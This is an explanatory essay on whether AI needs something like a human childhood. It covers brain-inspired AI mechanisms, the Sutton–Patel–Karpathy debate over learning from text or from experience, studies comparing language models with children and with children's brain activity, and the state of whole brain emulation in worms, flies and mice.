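As far as their developers have disclosed, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were developed without a body, parents or an early period of blurred vision like an infant's. Their abilities are therefore evidence of how far AI can get without a childhood. Some of their parts did come from research on brains and animals, and these show what borrowing from that research can achieve.

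### Ideas from brains and animals

In the late 1950s and 1960s, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the animal's view, and others responded to the same edge anywhere in a larger area. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with both kinds of unit in 1980, and in 1989 LeCun and his colleagues trained a similar one to read handwritten digits. Such networks use convolution, in which a small grid of weights w slides across the picture x and produces one number at each position:

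y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b),

where a and b run over the grid. A 3 × 3 grid has nine weights, whereas connecting every pixel of a 256 × 256 picture to every unit of an equally large layer would take more than four billion. The network has to learn what an edge looks like only once, because it uses the same nine weights everywhere. A brain can't do this, since each cell has its own connections. The engineers kept the principle but not the mechanism.

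Temporal-difference learning, which grew out of conditioning experiments on animals, later helped to explain how brains work. The learner keeps an estimate, V(s), of the future reward it can expect from state s, and corrects it using the error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz gave monkeys juice shortly after a signal. At first, their dopamine cells fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned what the signal meant, the cells fired at the signal instead, and they went quiet if the juice failed to come. The error δ follows the same pattern.

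Experience replay has a looser connection to biology. After a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus repeat their firing sequences while it sleeps. The network DeepMind trained on Atari games in 2015 similarly stored its recent experiences and learned from random samples of them. DeepMind also had a practical reason to do this, since consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network that learns from them in order tends to forget everything else.

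Attention, the central idea in today's language models, was inspired by human concentration. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* describes how the brain's ability to focus on one thing and block out the rest impressed the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in the early 2010s. His group gave neural networks a similar filter, so that a network working out what "it" refers to could highlight the nearby nouns and ignore other words. But a network that ignores some words completely can't learn by backpropagation, which can't trace an error back through an abrupt change. The researchers therefore let every word keep some influence, perhaps 80% for one noun and 20% for another. This "soft" attention became the key to the transformer.

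### Parts without a known counterpart in nature

The transformer went well beyond its inspiration. For each word i, the network computes a list of d numbers, qᵢ, that works like a search request, and for each word j it computes a list, kⱼ, that works like an index entry. The share of attention that word i gives to word j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d).

Entries that match the request better get a larger share. A model can do this across a text as long as a book and use the exact wording of any passage, whereas a human reader would remember the gist. *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain* (Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues, 2025) describes this working memory as implausibly large and precise for a model of the human brain.

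Backpropagation is further still from biology. Take a chain of three connections with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, so that an input x produces the output y = w₃w₂w₁x. If L measures the error, the effect on L of a small change in the first weight is

∂L/∂w₁ = (∂L/∂y) · w₃ · w₂ · x.

To correct the first connection, the procedure needs the exact strengths of the later ones. A computer can look them up, but neuroscientists know of no way for a brain cell to get this information. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, accepts that AI's learning algorithms have no known biological implementation. He still considers AI a reasonable provisional model of human learning, because people and AI face similar tasks and researchers lack a developed theory of how people learn.

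Leading AI systems learn from trillions of words of text, which no animal does. Brains have been a useful source of mechanisms for AI, though engineers changed most of them heavily. The borrowed ideas came from studies of cats, rats and other animals, and from observations of adults. None came from research on how a child's mind grows, so their success supports neuroscience as a source of ideas for AI more than it supports child development as a template.

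### Human-like ingredients and the Bitter Lesson

In 2017, Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman published *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, the best-known case for giving machines more of the abilities children have. They wanted machines to have an early grasp of physics and of people's goals, to explain events by their causes, to build new concepts out of old ones, and to use earlier learning to speed up later learning. In their view, designers could build these abilities in or the machine could learn them, as long as it had them when it met a new task.

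One example from Lake and colleagues was the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's network practised for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for two hours. Later versions nearly matched the professional, but they were still close to random play after five hours of practice. They added that a person who knows the game can immediately pursue a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, while the network would need retraining.

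Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". The price of computation keeps falling exponentially, but researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount, which makes adding human knowledge seem the obvious way to improve a program. This helps for a few years, until someone with far more computation does better with search or learning. For instance, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Michael Nielsen, in his notes on the essay, calls the temptation to build in expert knowledge extremely seductive.

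The Bitter Lesson argues against building a designer's own theory of thinking into a machine. Turing's child machine avoids this objection because it starts with little and learns the rest. Sutton objects to building in the contents of an adult mind, so a designer could accept his argument and still copy the way a child learns.

Since 2017, results have mostly supported Sutton's case against building knowledge in. In 2021, EfficientZero learned to play 26 Atari games from two hours of play on each. Its median score was 109%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. It used a learned model of each game and no built-in physics. Language models can pick up a new word or rule from one example and switch goals on request, although nobody programmed them with a theory of goals. But they first trained on far more text than anyone could read, so Lake and colleagues' point about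 efficiency still applies to a model's whole history, if not to each new task.

### Whether to learn from text or from experience

Sutton does not consider language models a triumph for the Bitter Lesson, even though they use enormous amounts of computation. He gave his reasons in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen as a result of an action. In his view, predicting the next word is not a real goal because it does not change anything in the world, and without a goal no reply is better than another. The model's weights also stay the same when a conversation takes an unexpected turn.

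Sutton pointed to infants, who wave their hands and move their eyes without being shown which muscles to use. He denied that children learn by imitation at first, dismissed school as an exception, and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. His template is therefore an animal that learns by trial and error, and the human child is just one example.

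Sutton is right that a baby who watches someone clap sees the result but not the muscle commands that produced it, whereas a language model's training text contains the very words it has to produce. But his claim that psychology has no basic learning process like imitation is too strong. In a 1988 experiment by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, most 14-month-olds who saw an adult press a panel with his forehead did the same a week later, and infants who had not seen it never did. Patel gave the example of Arctic seal hunting, which takes so many steps that no one could work it out alone. Sutton agreed that people learn it from their elders, but called this a small addition to what all animals do. That addition may still be the important part for a designer who wants a machine that can do science.

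Patel also pointed out that developers now use reinforcement learning to give language models goals, and that a model trained this way had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can compute the consequences of an assumption but has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world.

Patel gave his own view the following month in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He thinks imitation and reinforcement learning lie on a continuum, since each word a model predicts is an attempt one token long that is scored immediately. He compares human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but can still carry a civilisation to something better. According to a podcast transcript, he expects language models to reach general intelligence first and then build successors that learn as Sutton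 wants.

Rothschild argues that language models and game-playing programs all depend on feedback that compares a guess with a target, and that the target need not come from a human teacher. Sutton says this kind of supervised learning doesn't happen in nature. Rothschild agrees that it doesn't happen literally, but suggests that natural processes may turn other problems into supervised learning. For example, an animal that predicts what it will see next gets the right answer a moment later. Sutton accepts that animals learn by prediction. The remaining dispute is whether predicting people's words is a good start for a machine that will later learn from the consequences of its own actions.

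Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, so he now has a commercial interest in the answer. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the Bitter Lesson, because they first benefited from scale and were then limited by the finite amount of text on the internet. He and Javed argue that synthetic data won't solve this, because the world is vastly more complex than any simulation and a person still has to decide which data is good. For example, experts would have to understand how to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, before they could generate the right data to train a drone to do it, but they wouldn't be needed if the drone learned from its own flights.

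Sutton expects that once one robot has learned this way, its owner can copy it and let the copy carry on from there. If he is right, a developer might have to provide something like a childhood only once, which would weaken the objection that raising a machine takes too long.

Karpathy first compared AI systems to ghosts in an essay replying to Sutton, which *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts* dates to October 1, 2025. He doubts that animals are the blank learners Sutton wants to build. A zebra can walk soon after birth, too soon to have learned by trial and error. According to ishankhire's notes on a later interview (*Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy*, 2026), he said that a single algorithm that learned everything from the internet would be incredible, but that animals don't work this way because evolution has prepared them. He treats pre-training on text as a substitute for that preparation. In the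 essay, as reprinted by MarketNews, he regards the Bitter Lesson as "something platonic to pursue", an ideal that practical systems need not meet.

LeCun agrees with Sutton that text is not enough, but wants machines to learn mainly by watching. When he was still at Meta, he told Scientific American that researchers should "abandon generative models", which have to get every word or pixel right. He prefers networks that, like V-JEPA, ignore details nobody could predict. A separate controller would use such a network to predict the outcomes of possible actions and choose the action with the best outcome, much as people imagine the results of a decision. In September 2026, the French outlet Alliancy reported that he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

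### What models without a childhood had achieved by autumn 2026

For decades, critics said there were things neural networks would never do. Rothschild quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that such networks had succeeded mostly at pattern recognition, and that there were principled reasons to think they couldn't explain structured thinking or learning from one example.

Mathematics now provides the clearest evidence against this. FrontierMath is a set of original problems written by mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

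ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to childhood because it puts the player in unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, much as a child does with a new toy. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best of the leading models scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra scored 99.9% when run with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information the model has available during a long game.

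These results also make some fairly recent judgements outdated. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, speaking about earlier models, told Scientific American that no one should expect language models to think, because "They're language processors." It is much harder to argue that a system only processes language when it can solve research-level mathematics and work out the rules of new games, unless "thinking" requires something other than the ability to solve such problems.

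A high test score still doesn't guarantee good independent work. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had originally studied them rejected both results. The ARC Prize Foundation also says it is not claiming that Astra is a general intelligence. The scores do show that a machine can become an expert mathematician and explore an unfamiliar game without first developing as a child does.

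### The same tasks for children and machines

Even if models reach adult performance by a different route, their abilities might still resemble a child's along the way. Researchers can compare the order in which abilities appear, the kinds of mistakes children and models make, or only their final scores. Matching scores are weak evidence, because a child and a model can both get 60% while missing completely different questions.

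*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 openly available models and three commercial ones (GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada. The six tasks cover mathematics, vocabulary, understanding sentences, understanding other people's beliefs, completing visual patterns, and recognising rotated shapes (mental rotation).

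The children did not all see the same questions, because the software chose harder ones for those who were doing well. Tan and colleagues therefore estimated an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each question, using

P(correct) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)).

A child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73% chance. The full method also allows for lucky guesses.

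The models did well on language and mathematics. All scored near chance on mental rotation, and even the commercial models did poorly on visual patterns. The pattern of which tasks were hard was more similar to children's in larger models, though less similar than between two halves of the group of children. Within each task, the similarity between models and children was weak. Children were relatively better at addition and worse at fractions, while counting objects in a picture was the hardest kind of mathematics question for the models. Children also found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, whereas the models did better with solid shapes.

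The researchers compared mistakes as well, by running each model at least ten times on every question. If d(x) is the share of children who choose answer x and m(x) is the model's share, the difference between them is

D = Σ d(x) · log(d(x) / m(x)),

which is zero when the shares are the same. In mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about beliefs, the smallest models made mistakes most like those of less able children, who were often younger, and larger models were closer to abler children. The pattern did not hold for the other tasks.

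This is suggestive, but the measure is sensitive to rare answers. Suppose 10% of children choose a certain wrong answer. If the model chooses it in one run out of ten, that answer adds nothing to D. If the model never chooses it, the answer adds about 2.5, because the researchers replace zero with a tiny number. Small models also differ from young children in that they have finished their training, whereas a seven-year-old is still learning. Tan and colleagues could not test the order of acquisition, because the developers of the main model families have not released copies from different stages of training.

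In *Language acquisition* (2023), Evanson, Lakretz and King tested whether a language model learns grammar in the same order as children. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early language model, and checked each copy's grammar repeatedly during training. Children tend to master simple sentences first, then questions with words such as "what", then relative clauses. The three skills appeared in the same order in 46 of the 48 copies.

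Three skills can be learned in six orders, so chance would produce about eight matches. The researchers calculate a probability of around 10⁻³⁶ for 46 matches, but that treats the copies as independent. They are more like repeated runs of one experiment, because anything in the text or the network that makes simple sentences easier will affect every copy. It is fairer to say that one kind of model matched children on one sequence, which had a one-in-six chance of happening by luck. The models also improved at all three skills at once, though at different speeds, instead of completing one stage before starting the next.

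### Asking a model to act its age

In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can imitate a child of a given age. Their test, ChildAgentEval, has ten parts modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a standard intelligence test. The model completes them in a web browser by clicking and typing. Shen and colleagues told six models to act as if they were 7, 10, 13 or 16 years old, then converted the results to a scale on which the average child of that age scores 100.

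Giving GPT-5.4 only an age had little effect on its score. It earned 53% of the available points as a seven-year-old, 46% as a 13-year-old and 52% as a 16-year-old. Its converted scores show that its abilities were uneven.

| Ability | GPT-5.4 told to act 7 | GPT-5.4 told to act 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal knowledge | 180 | 137 |
| Working memory | 180 | 167 |
| Visual and abstract reasoning | 70 | 52 |
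| Processing speed | 79 | 68 |
| Overall | 131 | 103 |

The model's working memory is far better than nearly everyone else's and its visual reasoning is far worse, so it does not resemble a typical 16-year-old even though its overall score of 103 is about average for that age. Most of its scores are lower when it is compared with 16-year-olds than with 7-year-olds because the older group performs better, while the model performs about the same.

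Shen and colleagues then gave the models detailed limits for each age, based on recordings and writings of real children. They covered vocabulary, steps of reasoning and how much a model could remember from one page to the next. With these limits, GPT-5.4's score rose steadily from 41% to 50% as the target age increased. But its memory hardly changed. Even when imitating a six-to-eight-year-old, it repeated every list of digits correctly.

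The converted scores are rough because Shen and colleagues wrote new questions but converted the raw scores with existing tables of children's results. Some low scores may also come from the difficulty of operating a browser under time limits. The study compares only scores with age norms, so a steady rise with age shows that researchers can weaken a model in steps, not that the model develops as a child does. The study does count against the idea that an adult-level model contains an earlier, childlike version of itself that a user can call up by asking.

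### Toddlers' brains and trained networks

Evanson and colleagues, at Meta and the Rothschild Foundation Hospital in Paris, compared models with human brain activity. Surgeons had placed electrodes in the brains of the 46 participants, aged 2 to 46, as part of their care for severe epilepsy. These electrodes, more than 7,400 in all, recorded brain activity while the participants listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* for about 40 minutes on average.

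The researchers fed the same story to two networks and tested how well each network's internal activity predicted the brain's, and how well the brain's activity predicted the network's. One network, wav2vec 2.0, had learned from 53,000 hours of speech, and the other, Llama 3.1, from 15.6 trillion tokens of text. To find out what training contributed, they repeated the analysis with random weights and calculated

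training gain = R(trained) − R(random),

where R is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

Responses to the sounds of speech were present from age two and did not differ significantly with age. Responses to whole words were weaker in children aged two to five and reached fewer parts of the brain. When the researchers predicted Llama's activity from the brain's, the training gain was larger in people aged six and over than in the youngest group. Neuroscience News' *Using AI to Map a Child's Path to Language Mastery* quotes Jean-Rémi King, who led the research at Meta, as concluding that this is the first compelling evidence that AI can give new insights into how language develops in the brain.

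The study found that the features Llama gains from training were harder to detect in toddlers, but this doesn't show that toddlers match a network with random weights. When the researchers predicted in the other direction, from network to brain, training improved the match at every age, including the youngest. The Decoder's *How 'The Little Prince' and AI help us better understand language development* therefore goes further than the study supports when it reports that toddlers' brains resemble an untrained model.

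The evidence for the age difference is also weak. The p-values were 0.02 and 0.04, in a study that ran many such tests on a small number of people. The speech network showed no clear age effect on the same measure. Most importantly, the researchers examined each network only before and after training, and they studied different people at different ages. They did not compare mistakes or the order in which skills appear, so the study could only have found similar starting and finishing points. To show that development matches between those points, researchers would need copies of a model saved throughout its training and recordings of the same children over several years.

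### Whether the gaps come from a missing childhood

Supporters of the developmental template can explain the unevenness by the order of learning. A child handles blocks before learning the word "rotate", so the child's understanding of the word builds on the skill. A language model learns the word from text and may never acquire the skill. This explanation fits the results on mental rotation and visual patterns, where children do well compared with models that easily beat them at vocabulary.

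But other explanations fit equally well. Tan and colleagues cite work in which specialised vision networks solve mental rotation problems without any childlike development, so the weakness may lie in how general models process pictures. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months also shows that developers can close a very large gap without adding anything like infancy. If models' abilities were uneven because they lacked a childhood, the gaps should persist until developers add something like one, but many have already closed. A direct test would give LEVANTE-bench to a model trained on children's experience and to an otherwise identical one trained on web data. Tan and colleagues had no suitable child-trained model.

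The lack of learning after release is a bigger difference, but it has even less to do with childhood. People and other animals keep learning throughout their lives. Henry Molaison's case shows that a person can have a full childhood and later lose much of the ability to learn. After brain surgery in 1953, at the age of 27, he could form almost no lasting new memories of facts or events, yet he kept his language and intelligence. Similarly, a developer could raise a machine with great care and then freeze its weights.

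Developers freeze models after training because they can test a fixed model before release and serve the same one to millions of people. A network that keeps learning may also forget old skills. Sutton considers this forgetting "totally curable" with methods his group has developed, but nobody has yet demonstrated them in a model as capable as the leading ones.

Continual learning may not require changing the weights. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* includes the reply that a system as a whole can keep learning if a fixed model takes notes and looks things up. Astra's second ARC-AGI-3 result supports this, since better management of what the model kept in view raised its score by 37 points without changing its weights. Notes work well for anything a person could write down, such as the rules of a game or a customer's preferences. They would help Javed's drone much less, because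 it has to learn how echoes sound. Whether AI needs to learn as children do may depend on how much useful work requires skills that are hard to write down.

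## Copying the brain itself: whole brain emulation

In whole brain emulation, a developer would try to skip both training and childhood by copying a brain that already has an adult's abilities.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Its example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that it had none.

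Building an emulation takes three steps. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal, using electrodes or a protein that glows when a neuron is active. They may also switch on single neurons with light to see which others respond. Next they map the wiring, which requires a dead brain. They preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes to produce the wiring map, called a connectome. Finally, they write equations for the neurons, link them according to the map and adjust the unknown values until the model's activity matches the recordings. They hold back some recordings to test the model, and they can connect it to a virtual body to see whether it behaves like the animal.

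### Copying a brain without understanding it

In May 2007, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford held a workshop on emulating a human brain. The announcement, Oxford Martin School's *Workshop*, described the problem as formidable but with a well-defined goal. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussion into a roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They thought that emulation, unlike AI, could be achieved by extrapolating existing technology.

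Their reasoning is easiest to follow with an old games console. A programmer can write software that copies the console's chip, and it will then run any of the console's games, including games whose code the programmer has never read. Similarly, someone copying a brain would need a description of its parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, but no theory of how the whole brain thinks. In symbols,

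s(t + Δt) = F(s(t), x(t)),

where s is the state of all the parts, x is the input from the senses and F is the set of local rules. A scan supplies the starting state, s(0), and laboratory work on neurons supplies F. A computer then applies F again and again. If both are accurate enough, the copy will reason and tell jokes although nobody knows how s(0) makes it do so.

The argument depends on researchers finding a level of detail at which they understand the brain's parts, can scan them and have the computing power to simulate them. Everything below that level must be safe to ignore or average out. Copying a brain would then be mostly a matter of measurement and computing. Unlike a console's chip, though, a neuron has no manual. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, glial cells (which support neurons) and direct electrical links between cells among the details that might turn out to be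 essential. Finding out which of them matter requires some of the understanding of the brain that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A worm with a map but no convincing copy

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. In 1986, after 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published a map of its wiring, including about 5,000 chemical synapses. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons quotes the common objection that if scientists have had this map since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm, they can hardly hope to copy anything bigger.

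Attempts so far have been limited. OpenWorm, a project launched in 2011, built a virtual worm whose neurons moved its body but received no feedback from it. BAAIWorm, from 2024, added that feedback. Its virtual worm senses its surroundings and zigzags towards an attractive chemical, using 136 modelled neurons and 96 muscles. It does not yet model the whole nervous system or the worm's other behaviours.

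A wiring map leaves out much of what a modeller needs. It shows which neurons connect, but little about how strongly one affects another. OpenWorm's developers had measurements for only a few of the channels that carry current through the worm's cells, so they had to take other values from different species. Neurons also influence one another without synapses, through signalling molecules that spread between cells. Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light, measured the effect on others across 23,433 pairs, and found that the signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict.

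Recordings could make up for some of this, but the worm is hard to record because its head swings and its body bends into loops, which makes tracking software lose the neurons. The best recordings cover about half of its neurons, for minutes at a time. Quilee Simeon and colleagues used recordings from 284 worms to train networks that predict the worm's neural activity directly. The predictions were accurate for about 20 time steps. On the trend Zanichelli and colleagues report, extending this to 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

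The worm case is strong evidence against the idea that a wiring map is enough, but weaker evidence against emulation in general. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and nobody has yet done all three steps properly on one worm. This is a fair defence of emulation, but it also means that emulation has not yet succeeded in any animal.

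### Large models with guessed wiring

Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project began in Switzerland in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain. In 2009, he told an audience that a human brain could be built within ten years. The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013, with some related goals and roughly €1 billion over a decade. Hundreds of neuroscientists criticised its aims and management in an open letter the following year. Neither project produced a working copy of a whole brain, but they did produce useful software and data, and Blue Brain published models of parts of the rat brain, one with 4.2 million neurons.

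Blue Brain's modellers had no wiring map of a rat brain, so they used statistical rules to decide which neurons connect. Researchers at Fudan University in China also lacked a wiring map for a much larger model, which they ran in 2024. It simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips also used for AI, and *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes it as the closest thing to a human brain model. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but MRI cannot show individual neurons. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, five to ten times too few. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of brain activity would have taken ten hours. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator that works at the scale of 100 trillion synapses.

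These models show that computers can simulate as many neurons as a human brain has. They provide little evidence about emulation, because a network with the right number of neurons but the wrong connections is not a copy of anyone's brain.

### What the fly's wiring can predict

The adult fruit fly has given better results. By 2024, the FlyWire collaboration had mapped about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses in a female fly's brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a working model, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*.

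Each model neuron has a voltage, V, which rises when excitatory signals arrive and otherwise leaks back to its resting value. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The effect of neuron j on neuron i is

wᵢⱼ = c · Aᵢⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i, with a minus sign if j is inhibitory. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out how little else the model contains. All neurons have the same threshold and timing, and c is a single constant that the team chose by trial and error for the entire brain.

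When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to neurons that real flies need to start feeding. The model also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would activate motor neurons, and the team tested these predictions by switching on the neurons in living flies. The model also identified a small circuit for cleaning the antennae. These are good results for such a simple model, and they show that much of a fly's response to a taste or a touch can be predicted from its wiring. But Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silenced during the feeding test, and the model did not fly, court or learn.

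Mineault suggests that flies are favourable subjects because their brains are very similar from one fly to the next and their wiring determines much of what they do. In the mammalian cortex, far more depends on learning.

### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, cleaned itself and ate. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross calling the fly the first embodied whole brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. Futurism also reported that the model had predicted the simulated fly's movements with 95% accuracy. That can't describe the 2024 study, because the model had no body then. Shiu, who now works for Eon, had tested its predictions about neurons.

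Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model updates, and a program reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 such neurons. In the model, two of them control turning and another controls forward speed. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, convert these commands into leg movements.

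The team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. The visual system was connected but had little effect on behaviour, so Eon called it "decorative". Hunger and learning were largely missing, and the fly could not yet escape threats. Eon warned against taking the result as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

The demonstration therefore shows that a simplified brain model can steer an existing walking program, not that the brain model itself can walk. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made this point by connecting the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and training another network to translate between them. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that this combination also walked, even though the worm has no legs. The fly's response to taste may still depend on real fly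 wiring, since Shiu had tested that circuit separately. To find out how much the wiring contributes, researchers could replace it with random connections and see which behaviours disappear. Shiu told The Transmitter that the system is not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

A new map could make a stronger test possible. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported the release of a map of a male fly's complete central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons. It includes the nerve cord, which connects the brain to the muscles and was missing from Eon's model. People quickly used the map to make virtual flies play video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensing to movement. The fly that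 played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had been trained heavily on one song and made little use of what it saw.

### From a fly to a mouse to a person

Young zebrafish may be the best candidates for the first convincing emulation. They have about 100,000 neurons and transparent bodies, so a microscope can record most of the brain. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva as it responded to moving images and other stimuli. They then scanned the same larva's brain, which lets modellers match each neuron's activity to its connections. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and people are still correcting the wiring map. In mice, the largest detailed map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain.

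A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for flies and young zebrafish. Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches, so correcting the tracing alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. The table combines these prices with Schons's estimates of the computing power needed to run simple models.

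| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Cost of a map at recent prices | $14 million | $70 billion | $86 trillion, at the mouse price |
| Price per neuron needed for a $1 billion map | already reached | about $10 | about $0.01 |
| Images at 10-nanometre resolution | about 80 terabytes | about 1 exabyte | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes |
| GPUs to run a simple model | 1 | about 20 | about 20,000 |

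The image sizes follow from the volume of the brain. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ cubes that measure 10 nanometres on each side. At two bytes per cube, an image of a mouse brain of about 450 cubic millimetres takes 9 × 10¹⁷ bytes, or roughly one exabyte (10¹⁸ bytes, a thousandth of a zettabyte).

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated the cost of a complete mouse connectome. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing, would add $7 billion to $21 billion. That is $100 to $300 per neuron, which is less than Schons's $1,000 and must be based on much faster work than today's. The whole project could take 17 years. A mouse neuron can take 40 hours to correct. At that speed, a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, or a year's work for 1.4 million people.

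Schons argues that this cost will soon fall sharply. In 2025, Google released PATHFINDER, an AI system that he says reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80. That would cut Wellcome's proofreading estimate to between $90 million and $260 million. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, is developing protein labels that give each neuron its own combination of colours, so software is less likely to confuse it with its neighbours. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue with a gel until synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes, could make imaging cheaper too. Schons expects the first mouse map to cost a few hundred million dollars, and a human map about $100 billion.

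The recording step is harder to scale. Current microscopes can record a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements per second. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would require 14 billion measurements per second in a mouse, 700 times as many, and 17 trillion in a person. Light also scatters in deep tissue, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, so modellers will have to work out how neurons behave from their structure and molecules. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) addresses this problem. Unless someone solves it in a fish or a fly, a perfect map of a human brain will be of limited use for emulation.

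### Why a map of an adult leaves out development

A connectome is a map of a brain's wiring at the moment the brain was preserved. In Dupoux and colleagues' notation, an adult's connectome contains part of one late state, but not the genome φ, the earlier states from A₀ onwards, or the rules that turn each state into the next.

A brain changes at several speeds. Some synapses strengthen for a second or less after use, others change for hours or longer, and over days and weeks neurons grow new connections and lose old ones. An emulation without the slower changes might behave normally for a few minutes but could not form a lasting memory. It would resemble Henry Molaison after his operation, or a language model with fixed weights. It could still count as an emulation under the web edition of Zanichelli and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, which sets minimum requirements for wiring,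 cell types, neuron models and timing, but none for learning. Schons's own list does require changes in wiring, and he says no existing model has everything on it.

Slicing a brain to map it allows only one look, so researchers cannot watch the same synapses for weeks. Doing so would make the rules of change easier to learn. They can instead compare animals of different ages. Teams have mapped the brains of worms at several stages of growth and of both a larval and an adult fly, but no such maps exist for a human child. These comparisons show what changes with age, but the maps come from different animals, and several rules could produce the same differences.

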